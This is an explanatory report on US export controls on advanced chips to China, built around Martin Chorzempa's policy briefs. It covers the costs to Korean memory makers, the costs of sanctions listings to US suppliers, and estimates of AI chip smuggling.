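# Martin Chorzempa on the effectiveness of US chip export controls on China

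## The US chip controls and Chorzempa's work on them

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. These restrictions are export controls, which are rules that forbid selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, lists the government's stated aims as keeping China from getting advanced chips and the means to produce them, slowing its development of rival capabilities, and preserving the American lead. Whether the controls have achieved these aims, and at what cost to American and allied companies, is disputed.

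Martin Chorzempa, an economic policy researcher, has tried to work out what US chip controls cost. He is a senior fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE), a research institute in Washington. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Martin Chorzempa* page lists his fields as including export controls, foreign investment screening, financial technology and digital currency. Two of his policy briefs are most relevant here. *How US chip controls on China benefit and cost Korean firms* (Chorzempa, 2023) covers South Korean chipmakers, which make around 40 percent of their memory chips in China, according to its abstract. The second brief, from 2024, covers the lists on which the US government names foreign firms it wants to cut off.

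### How a control works

BIS can restrict exports by product or by buyer. To restrict a product, it sets a technical threshold, such as a level of computing performance, and exporters need a licence to send chips above that level to a restricted country. To restrict a buyer, it puts a company or institute on the Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to sell that buyer controlled US goods, including goods they could sell to other firms in the same country without one.

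In both cases BIS decides each application under a review policy announced in advance, which may be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review, or a presumption of denial. Even under a presumption of denial, BIS can approve individual applications, as it made clear in October 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, between November 2020 and April 2021, although both were on the Entity List. For SMIC the restriction applied to technology for making chips below the 10-nanometre generation, while older technology, at 14 nanometres and above, needed no licence. It is therefore hard to tell from a rule's text alone how much trade it stops, and much of the information about BIS's licensing decisions is confidential.

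Two other instruments matter for firms outside the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, so it can bind a factory in Taiwan or Korea. The validated end-user programme eases restrictions by letting BIS approve a particular buyer in advance, after which suppliers can ship to it without a separate licence each time.

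The US controls cover AI chips, chipmaking equipment and exports to named firms, and each type works differently. A Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted AI chip may try to smuggle it, rent it in another country or use a domestic substitute. Equipment controls aim to limit China's production of those substitutes. They also affect factories that already have their machines, because the machines need regular servicing and parts. Listing a firm restricts its access to many products, but its effectiveness depends on BIS naming the right firm. Chorzempa's 2023 brief is mainly about equipment and his 2024 brief is mainly about listings, while most of the political argument since 2025 has been about AI chips.

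### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the first broad package of controls on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced processors and, for certain uses, chipmaking equipment. It also tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. The restricted processors included Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard chips for building large AI models. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. It cut the speed of the A800's link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, which brought the chip under the threshold but left it useful for AI work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later used the H800 for one of its language models.

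A year later, in October 2023, BIS closed that gap by counting a chip's total processing performance and its performance density (roughly, computing power per area of silicon), so the A800 and H800 now needed licences too. It also required licences for chips going to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever they took delivery, but exempted some foreign-owned factories in China from parts of the equipment rules. Nvidia then released another set of chips for China, including the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, which suits it to running AI models that are already trained.

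In December 2024, BIS imposed country-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data, and on equipment for advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment and added 140 entities to the Entity List. According to the Congressional Research Service, this package brought South Korean firms operating in China under the controls.

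The Biden administration's last large step, the AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025, would have set up a worldwide licensing system with three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners would have needed no licences. In most other countries, the rule would have capped the computing power that each company could install per country, and chips would have gone mainly to pre-approved data centres. China, Russia and North Korea would have faced a presumption of denial. The rule was meant to stop China from using third countries to obtain chips it could not buy directly or to rent computing power over the internet.

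None of this took practical effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS promised a replacement at the time but did not settle what it would contain, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But by July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had told a House committee, "I don't think the rule is worth replacing," as AsiaOne reported in *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). For a year and a half, then, a Chinese company could not buy a top Nvidia chip without a licence but could often rent time on one in another country.

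### The H20 and H200 reversals

The same administration first tightened and then loosened the controls on chips sold directly. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a licence for them. Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, puts the reversal three months later, when the government assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. (The dates vary a little between accounts. The Congressional Research Service gives May for the ban in a table while citing an Nvidia filing from April, and gives both July and August for the licence. An assurance in July and formal approval in August would fit most of this.)

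In return for the approval, Nvidia and its competitor AMD, which received permission for a similar chip, were to give the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. This raised a legal question, because the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports and a separate statute bars BIS from charging fees for licences. People who want American chipmakers to sell more abroad also objected. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) that a government that needs revenue should raise it through ordinary taxes, not through deals with firms that depend on its approval.

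By then the US had begun trading controls for Chinese concessions. In May 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, and in July it dropped the requirement after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets.

The H200 was a larger concession than the H20, because it is a full-strength chip of the H100's generation and far more capable. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 percent share for the US government. In January 2026 BIS implemented the decision with a rule that replaced the presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review.

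Sales were slow to follow. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, reportedly including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. In July Kessler described exports so far as "minimal". Reluctance at the top of BIS does not seem to explain the delay. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Beijing caused part of the delay. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that China had let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under its own import licences. The US was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

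Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in its third quarter. It has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report of 18 November. When trade figures show few H200s reaching China, the cause may be a US refusal, a Chinese refusal, or a buyer's preference for a domestic chip. Only a US refusal counts as an effect of US export controls.

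Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July 2026 that BIS had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since the previous October, the longest such gap in more than a decade. According to AsiaOne, Reuters had reported a month earlier that the Commerce Department was holding back listings for DeepSeek, the memory maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

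### The November 2026 rule

The policy changed again in November 2026, amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November, before the public had commented. The research firm Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), calls the rule the biggest technology control of Trump's second term and attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

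The rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, so an American cloud company can still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this provision.

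A separate provision covers the renting of computing power and applies worldwide. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The same rule applies to companies from Macau and from any country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews these applications case by case. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres as well as within one. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 comes to a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a modest cluster by the standards of companies that train leading models.

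The control also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after receiving its chips, the operator needs a licence. Operators that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media, on the ground that they do not pose the same security threat. It also narrows the ways foreign factories can show that a chip they make for a customer falls outside the controls, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List.

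In an interview published on 3 December, Chorzempa said that Commerce had closed a loophole that let Chinese firms rent chips in Malaysia, and that losing this access could hurt China's AI capabilities in the short term, according to a summary in EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026). According to the same summary, how far the loss will help China build its own chip industry remains an open question.

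### What "effective" can mean

Whether the controls are effective depends on which of three claims is meant. The distinction helps in reading Chorzempa, though it is not his own.

One claim is that a control denies China a capability, such as the computing power its developers want or the ability to make chips of a given generation. The October 7 controls had aims of this sort, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington summarised as cutting off China's access to AI chips, blocking the design software needed for high-end chips, and holding back advanced manufacturing. A claim of denial is comparatively easy to test, at least in principle, because a single well-documented cluster of smuggled or rented chips is evidence against it.

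A weaker claim is that a control slows China down. Leaks matter less to this claim, since a control that half of shipments evade may still make computing power scarcer and more expensive. But the claim is harder to test, because that requires choosing a date and estimating where China would have been by then without the control. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, holds that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Rhodium Group's projections show how much the choice of year can matter. Under strict enforcement, including an end to H200 licences, US computing capacity in 2027 is projected to be twelve times what is available to Chinese firms, against six times otherwise. By 2030, under the same strict policy, the gap is seventeen times if China's own chip production grows slowly, and only five times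 if it grows fast. If strict controls push China to build faster, as Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and others have argued, then the policy that widens the US lead in 2027 could reduce it by 2030.

The third claim is that a control achieves its denial or delay without doing unacceptable harm. The possible harms include lost sales, which leave companies less money for research; damage to allied companies that the rules affect incidentally; retaliation, such as China's restrictions on gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets; and any boost to Chinese substitutes. Economists can estimate some of these. Whether they are acceptable also depends on how dangerous one thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be, and on who bears the harm, which may not be the country that wrote the rule. Chorzempa's two briefs mostly address this claim, and the Korean chipmakers are his most detailed example of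 harm to an ally.

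## What the controls did to Korean chipmakers

The two main kinds of memory chip are DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. The South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix are among the largest makers of both kinds, and each has factories in China. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, at a plant it took over from Intel.

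The October 7 controls affected these plants almost by accident. They covered factories in China making NAND with 128 or more layers of storage cells, or DRAM at 18 nanometres or finer. They applied to American service staff as well as to machines. Triolo (2023), in *South Korea*, writes that Commerce Department officials scrambled over the following weekend to draft a private letter exempting the foreign-owned plants for a year. Industry officials told him that the toolmakers had been minutes from withdrawing their staff. When Chorzempa published his brief in July 2023, the exemption had about three months left.

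### The argument of the 2023 brief

According to the brief's abstract, the controls largely spared Korean chip sales to China but put production there at risk. The two firms made around 40 percent of their memory in China, in plants that depend on machines and servicing from the United States and other countries that also control equipment exports. Chorzempa thought the US government was unlikely to cut off what the plants needed to keep running, but it had signalled that it would not allow the new technology they needed to upgrade.

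A memory plant that cannot upgrade falls behind quickly. NAND makers compete by stacking more layers of cells to fit more storage on the same area of silicon, so a plant stuck at an old layer count has higher costs per unit of storage. Chorzempa expected the Korean firms' plants in China to become uncompetitive "over the next few years", after which the firms would have to close or sell them. They would then need new factories elsewhere, at great expense even with subsidies, while writing off their Chinese investments.

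Selling the plants may never have been realistic. Triolo pointed out that Chinese firms could not buy a plant that operated above the technical thresholds, and that there were few other buyers. He thought the US and South Korean governments might compensate the companies, because US policy would in effect determine when they had to abandon investments worth billions of dollars.

Chorzempa weighed these costs against a large benefit to the Korean firms. The same controls kept advanced equipment from Chinese memory makers, which shut off Chinese competition in memory chips. He warned that profiting from tension between two powers was risky for Korea, which depends on both.

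### The Micron backfill dispute

In December 2022 the United States put Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main NAND maker, on the Entity List. The following March China opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, the American memory maker. It then declared that Micron had failed, and barred operators of critical information infrastructure from using its products. The Chinese regulator never said exactly which companies counted as such operators, and many firms began asking suppliers for products with no Micron parts. US officials urged Korean companies not to take over the sales Micron lost.

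Chorzempa doubted that such a promise could work. Asia Business Daily's *'US-China Tech Competition Battlefield'*, a press account of the brief, gives his reasons. Memory makers sell partly through distributors, and he expected the market to improve in the second half of 2023, so Samsung would get more Chinese orders anyway and could not tell which of them would otherwise have gone to Micron. A cap on sales would also need a baseline, and memory sales swing so widely that the choice of date would largely decide the outcome. A cap based on sales during a slump would prevent an ordinary recovery, while one based on peak sales would leave room to take much of Micron's business.

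Refusing orders would also have been expensive. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, had many customers outside China and could give up some Chinese sales without worrying about revenue, but Samsung and SK Hynix were selling into a weak market. Competitors that agree to hold their market shares constant also risk an antitrust suit, so Chorzempa thought governments had to make any such agreement.

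That would deal with the antitrust problem but would not make the orders any easier to trace. A discovery in September 2023 suggests how hard tracing is. Engineers took apart a new Huawei phone and found SK Hynix memory inside, although SK Hynix had been barred from shipping to Huawei since September 2020. The company said it had complied with the rules and opened an investigation. Triolo thought the chips probably came from an old stockpile but did not rule out distributors. If a chipmaker has to investigate how its chips reached a banned customer, it is unlikely to know which orders from permitted customers used to go to Micron.

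Asia Business Daily also says South Korea's Ministry of Economy and Finance sponsored the brief. The ministry had an obvious interest in the conclusion about Micron, but the argument can be judged independently of its funding.

### Did Korean chip sales to China fall?

In 2022 about 72 percent of South Korea's memory exports went to China, including Hong Kong. If the controls had reduced those sales, Chorzempa would have overlooked a large cost. Kim and Cho concluded that they had, in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports* (KDI Journal of Economic Policy, 2024). They estimated that after October 2022 Korean semiconductor exports to China fell by 13.7 percent and memory exports by 31.9 percent.

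Kim and Cho used detailed product-level customs records for each month from January 2018 to March 2024 and marked the products that fall under US export control codes. They then tested whether exports of those products to China and Hong Kong changed, compared with other products and destinations, after the US tightened its rules in 2020, 2022 and 2023. Only the October 2022 change was associated with a significant fall in total exports, of 13.7 percent (e^(−0.147) − 1, from a coefficient of −0.147 in a logarithmic regression).

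The regression accounts for a worldwide memory downturn by including a separate term for each product in each month, which absorbs anything that moved a product's exports everywhere at once, such as a global fall in prices. Another set of terms, for each destination in each month, absorbs anything that moved exports of all products to one country, such as a weak Chinese economy. Neither set can absorb a memory slump that was worse in China than elsewhere.

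Kim and Cho found that the unit price of memory sold to China fell by 34.6 percent, while the change in volume was not statistically significant. They interpret this as a shift towards simpler chips to get around the controls. A slump in Chinese memory prices would produce much the same result, but they do not discuss the downturn. Chinese prices would also have fallen relative to those elsewhere, even without the controls, if buyers in other countries moved to expensive AI memory in those months while Chinese buyers kept to phone and PC chips.

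The estimate also depends heavily on a small comparison group, because about 92 percent of Korean chip exports to China and Hong Kong fall under a control code. A code classifies the product, but whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the destination, the buyer and the use. For memory, the October 7 controls mainly restricted chipmaking tools. When Kim and Cho ignored the codes and counted all chips, the estimated fall in total exports was larger, although the fall in memory was smaller. They suggest that controls on one product may reduce sales of related ones, but the result would also fit a general weakness in chip sales to China.

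The study is therefore decent evidence that Korean memory did worse in China than in other markets after October 2022, but weak evidence that the controls were the reason. It does not refute Chorzempa's claim, at least for the period when he was writing. His claim became less accurate in December 2024, when BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a kind of DRAM that both Korean firms make.

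### The plants since 2023

In October 2023, BIS gave the Korean plants validated end-user status, which spared them individual licences for everything except extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced tools for printing circuits. BIS said the decision resulted from close consultation with Seoul to protect chip supply chains, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). It was Washington's first decision after Chorzempa's brief, and it meant that the ban on upgrades he expected applied only to EUV for the next two years.

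The Trump administration ended the arrangement in August 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called it a "Biden-era loophole" in a press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). The agency's rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), removed the Samsung, SK Hynix and Dalian plants from the programme from 31 December. BIS expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year as a result. It intended to license equipment for running existing plants but not for expanding or upgrading them, which is very close to the policy Chorzempa had described two years earlier.

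The day before the change took effect, The Star's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025) reported that both firms had received licences for 2026. The licences limit quantities, and the companies have to negotiate new ones each year.

Yet both companies are upgrading their Chinese plants. Reuters reported on 21 October 2026 that Samsung was moving Xi'an from NAND of about 200 layers to 286, and that SK Hynix was moving Dalian from 192 layers to 240 or more (relayed in 권 2026, *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*). Both companies confirmed the upgrades and said they were consulting closely with the US government. One source said SK Hynix had approval to make products of up to 240 layers. Reuters could not establish how much of the necessary equipment Washington had licensed, so either BIS is applying its stated policy loosely or the firms are relying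 largely on tools they already have.

Samsung aimed to produce 40,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) of the new NAND a month by December 2027, according to the Reuters report. Korean press accounts a month later, summarised in 凤凰网's *三星西安V9闪存月产能拟一年扩至5万片，中国NAND格局生变* (2026), described a planned rise from about 10,000 wafers a month to 50,000 within a year. Samsung told Reuters that it was not expanding capacity, and much of the increase comes from converting older lines. But the Korean accounts also describe a new plating line going into an empty clean room, and it is not obvious which side of BIS's distinction that falls on.

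SK Hynix has also been spending more in China. In 2025 it invested more than 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in Wuxi and Dalian, raising its spending by 102 percent in Wuxi and 52 percent in Dalian. These figures come from its annual report, as cited in *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Companies preparing to close their plants would not usually increase investment in them. China still accounted for 40 to 45 percent of SK Hynix's NAND output and 35 to 40 percent of its DRAM output in 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce.

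Washington has been less willing to allow expansion. SK Hynix wanted licences for American equipment to fill empty space at Dalian. Its US subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to build two NAND plants in New York for about $45 billion if the licences were granted, since the extra Chinese output would have helped pay for them. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reported in November that Solidigm executives had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August. Kessler, the head of BIS, still opposed sending more American tools to China for upgrades or expansion, though the department had not formally refused. On 4 December The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reported that Solidigm had abandoned the New York site because the licences had not come through and the NAND market had slowed.

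Chorzempa had assumed that Korean firms would build replacements elsewhere as their Chinese plants declined. But Solidigm's plan depended on a growing plant in Dalian to finance the replacement, so the control on that plant may have delayed the company's move away from China.

His forecast could still come true for DRAM. The upgrades in Xi'an and Dalian are all to NAND production, which has so far advanced mainly by adding layers, without EUV machines. DRAM makers increasingly rely on EUV, and Triolo expected all DRAM products to use it widely by 2027 or 2028. If EUV machines remain unavailable in China, the Wuxi plant will fall behind SK Hynix's other factories even if BIS renews its licence every year.

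### Chinese memory makers in 2026

The benefit Chorzempa identified has held up less well than his account of the costs. In October 2022 YMTC had a very small share of the world NAND market, and some observers put it four generations and eight years behind the leaders, according to Triolo. American toolmakers then withdrew their staff from YMTC and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main DRAM maker.

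By the second quarter of 2026, YMTC ranked third in the world in NAND shipments, with a 16.5 percent share, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (Chen 2026). In China, it has overtaken Samsung. The research firm Omdia puts YMTC's share of the Chinese NAND market at 38.5 percent, up from 28 percent in 2025, while Samsung's fell from 36 to 33.5 percent and SK Hynix's from 20 to 17 percent. YMTC mostly makes NAND with 160 and 232 layers, and small amounts with 294, all above the 128-layer threshold in the October 7 controls. Samsung has reportedly licensed some of YMTC's wafer-bonding patents.

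CXMT, which started further behind, has also grown. Its share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 9 percent a year later. 박 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, puts Samsung's share at 38 percent, SK Hynix's at 29 percent and Micron's at 21 percent.

The controls did not stop Chinese competition in ordinary memory. They may have slowed it, but no one can know how large YMTC and CXMT would have become with free access to American tools. Chen reports that both still lag in manufacturing yields, equipment and advanced products such as HBM. The Korean firms' protection looks most durable in HBM. Counterpoint thinks CXMT's share could fall as Samsung and SK Hynix sell more next-generation HBM.

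For now, the boom in AI data centres hides much of the effect on Korean profits. World DRAM revenue rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose about 4 percent in the same quarter, so nearly all the growth came from higher prices. SK Hynix reported an operating margin of almost 80 percent. But CXMT is also earning boom prices and is using the money to expand. Morgan Stanley estimates that CXMT could have roughly 15 percent of world DRAM capacity by 2028. In NAND, prices fell across all product lines in November, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. If that happens, competition from YMTC will matter more to the Korean firms.

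The cost and benefit Chorzempa describes also affect each other. Samsung and SK Hynix are upgrading their Chinese plants partly to keep up with Chinese rivals. If BIS strictly enforced its policy against upgrades, it would weaken the Korean firms in the one large market where YMTC already leads. YMTC, which is on the Entity List, would probably gain some of the business they lost.

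## Sanctions lists, their costs and the ways around them

*The rise of US economic sanctions on China* (Chorzempa, Lovely and Wan, 2024) presents a new dataset of Chinese entities on US government sanctions lists. According to the brief's abstract, the first Trump administration put three times as many Chinese entities on export control and other sanctions lists as the previous four administrations combined, and the Biden administration added even more. Most of the targets are in high-tech sectors, especially electronics, defence, aviation and space.

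Other counts, which follow different rules, also show a rise. Rhodium Group's *The Urge to Merge* (2024) counts 179 listed Chinese entities in 2016, 671 in 2020 and 1,412 by July 2024. *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, covers only the Entity List and the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, which freezes a target's American assets and bars Americans from dealing with it at all. The first Trump administration added 259 Chinese names to the Entity List and 216 to the SDN list. By the end of August 2024, the Biden administration had added 412 and 432.

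Chorzempa and his co-authors warn that the sanctions tools are so complex that it is difficult to assess their effectiveness.

### Why counting listings does not measure their effect

A count of listings is only a rough measure of how often the government used a tool, because the total depends on what counts as an entity. BIS lists subsidiaries separately, and CNAS counts each one. Of the 71 Chinese entities that the first Trump administration put on the Entity List for evading sanctions and controls on Iran, 55 were Huawei and its affiliates. Sanctions under the SDN list, by contrast, automatically cover any company at least half owned by the target, so a single entry can reach a whole corporate group. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues began with 1,120 Chinese entries on three BIS lists and had 732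 entities left after removing aliases.

The lists also serve many purposes. Both administrations used the SDN list mainly against Chinese persons who had helped countries such as Iran, North Korea and Russia. In the first eight months of 2024, the Biden administration sanctioned 124 Chinese persons for their links to Russia. Thirty of the first Trump administration's Entity List additions were a response to land reclamation in the South China Sea. These listings add to the total but have little effect on whether China can make advanced chips.

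An export control also does little to a firm that bought nothing from the United States. Crosignani and colleagues could match only 92 of the 732 listed entities to American suppliers in a commercial database. The true number is probably higher, since the database relies on sources such as public filings and news reports, but 235 of the entities were universities and other institutions, not companies.

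A rising count can even be a sign of failure. If a listed company buys through an affiliate, BIS has to list the affiliate too, so the total goes up because the first listing didn't stop the company from buying. Crosignani and colleagues note that the Commerce Department often adds more subsidiaries of the same parent after discovering that they might acquire controlled technology for it. Likewise, the gap in Chinese listings that Meeks complained about in July 2026 does not mean that BIS had no evaders left to list.

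Chorzempa and his co-authors also complain that officials choose targets "under a veil of secrecy", which raises questions about accountability. BIS does give reasons for its listings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and CNAS used them to sort the listings by purpose. But the Treasury does not always explain why it listed a particular name, and outsiders rarely learn why an agency left a company off. This matters for fairness and for measuring effectiveness, because no one can test whether a listing worked without knowing what it was meant to prevent.

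According to the brief, isolating Chinese firms could reduce innovation at American and allied companies, increase circumvention, and speed up innovation in China.

### What listings cost American suppliers

Crosignani and colleagues studied American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had listed. In the twenty days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent relative to the prediction of a standard stock market model, an average loss of $857 million per company. Across the 156 affected suppliers, that comes to about $130 billion in lost market value, the study's best-known figure.

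They then followed the suppliers for three years and compared them with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent relative to the comparison group. The suppliers dropped unlisted Chinese customers as well as those BIS had listed, perhaps because they feared that the unlisted firms would be listed next or would resell to a listed one. They did not make up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

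The study's selection of cases may overstate the revenue loss. When BIS listed a customer several times under different names, Crosignani and colleagues kept the case only if the first listing was also the one that hurt the supplier's share price most, which removed 17 of the 156 cases. They did this to exclude listings of minor subsidiaries, but it also favours cases in which investors expected serious harm. They report similar but noisier results with all the cases included.

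The study behind the $130 billion figure uses share price data for listings from 2010 to 2022. It measures the effect of naming particular customers, not of restricting a product for a whole country. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* wrongly attributes the figure to the announcement of the October 7 controls. The figure is therefore directly relevant to Chorzempa's 2024 brief but is little help in estimating what the AI chip rules cost Nvidia. CSIS reports that an index of the largest American chip companies fell 8 percent after the October 7 controls were announced and later recovered.

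The evidence is thinner on innovation, which was the brief's concern. Capital spending by the affected suppliers held steady, which Crosignani and colleagues read as a sign that the controls had not much changed the firms' long-term investment opportunities. But capital spending pays for buildings and machines, and a chip designer invests mainly in research. The study does not measure research spending, which falling revenue may well have reduced.

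Long (2025) forecast larger losses in *Decoupling Risks*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. Using an economic model, Long estimated that American firms could lose about $77 billion in semiconductor sales in the first year after a complete break with China. The United States has not made such a break, so the estimate does not measure the effect of the existing controls. In the model, firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan gain about $62 billion between them, while firms in mainland China gain $9 billion. Crosignani and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data, with revenue rising at non-American suppliers of listed Chinese firms. Allied companies can thus gain from US controls as sellers, through backfill, and still lose as manufacturers, as the Korean chipmakers could with their plants in China.

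The October 7 controls also directly restricted chipmaking equipment, but China's purchases of it from the United States fell only 8 percent, from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2023, according to figures from the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator that CSIS cites. CSIS suggests that Chinese firms were buying more of the older machines that the rules still allowed.

But customs figures leave out machines that American companies ship from other countries. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compared equipment exports from the United States with the equipment sales in China of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three largest US toolmakers. The sales were 1.1 times the exports in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. The three companies' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year in that period, probably because Chinese chipmakers were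 stockpiling machines before the next round of controls.

The toolmakers did not lose the Chinese market in those years, but the controls did some harm to American manufacturing, as the companies expanded plants in Singapore and Malaysia. Industry sources told CSIS that much of this shift began as a legal way to avoid controls that then applied only to goods leaving the United States.

### Smuggled AI chips

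Most of the evidence on circumvention concerns AI chips, which the United States restricts for all of China, not only for listed firms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China at the time. The estimate does not include chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, a practice that was generally legal.

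Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates, with more weight on the first. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. The researchers reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of grey-market dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, for a median of about 700,000.

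The most important assumption is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent, which draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is 10 to 80 percent, though a note in the same report gives the upper limit as 60.

Two cases also make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. They involve the server maker Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singapore company that BIS listed in November 2026. The Megaspeed figure is the gap between the at least 136,000 processors the company imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites, rather than a count of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

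Two earlier estimates are broadly similar to Epoch AI's. CNAS researchers estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. But the ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS one, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

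The Super Micro case is the largest prosecution so far. According to *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which the US Department of Justice published in March 2026, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 on the instructions of three people, including a co-founder of the manufacturer. The company posed as the end user while servers went on to China. The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought, though press reports often treat it as the value of what was smuggled. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers reached China, but they give a figure only for those diverted in a few weeks of spring 2025, which were worth at least $510 million. Epoch AI assumes in its model that the smuggled total was between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

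One of the three defendants, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls and to three other counts (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant. The indictment also accuses Sun of deceiving a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect servers that had already left for China. If he did, even an on-site check may not establish where the chips are.

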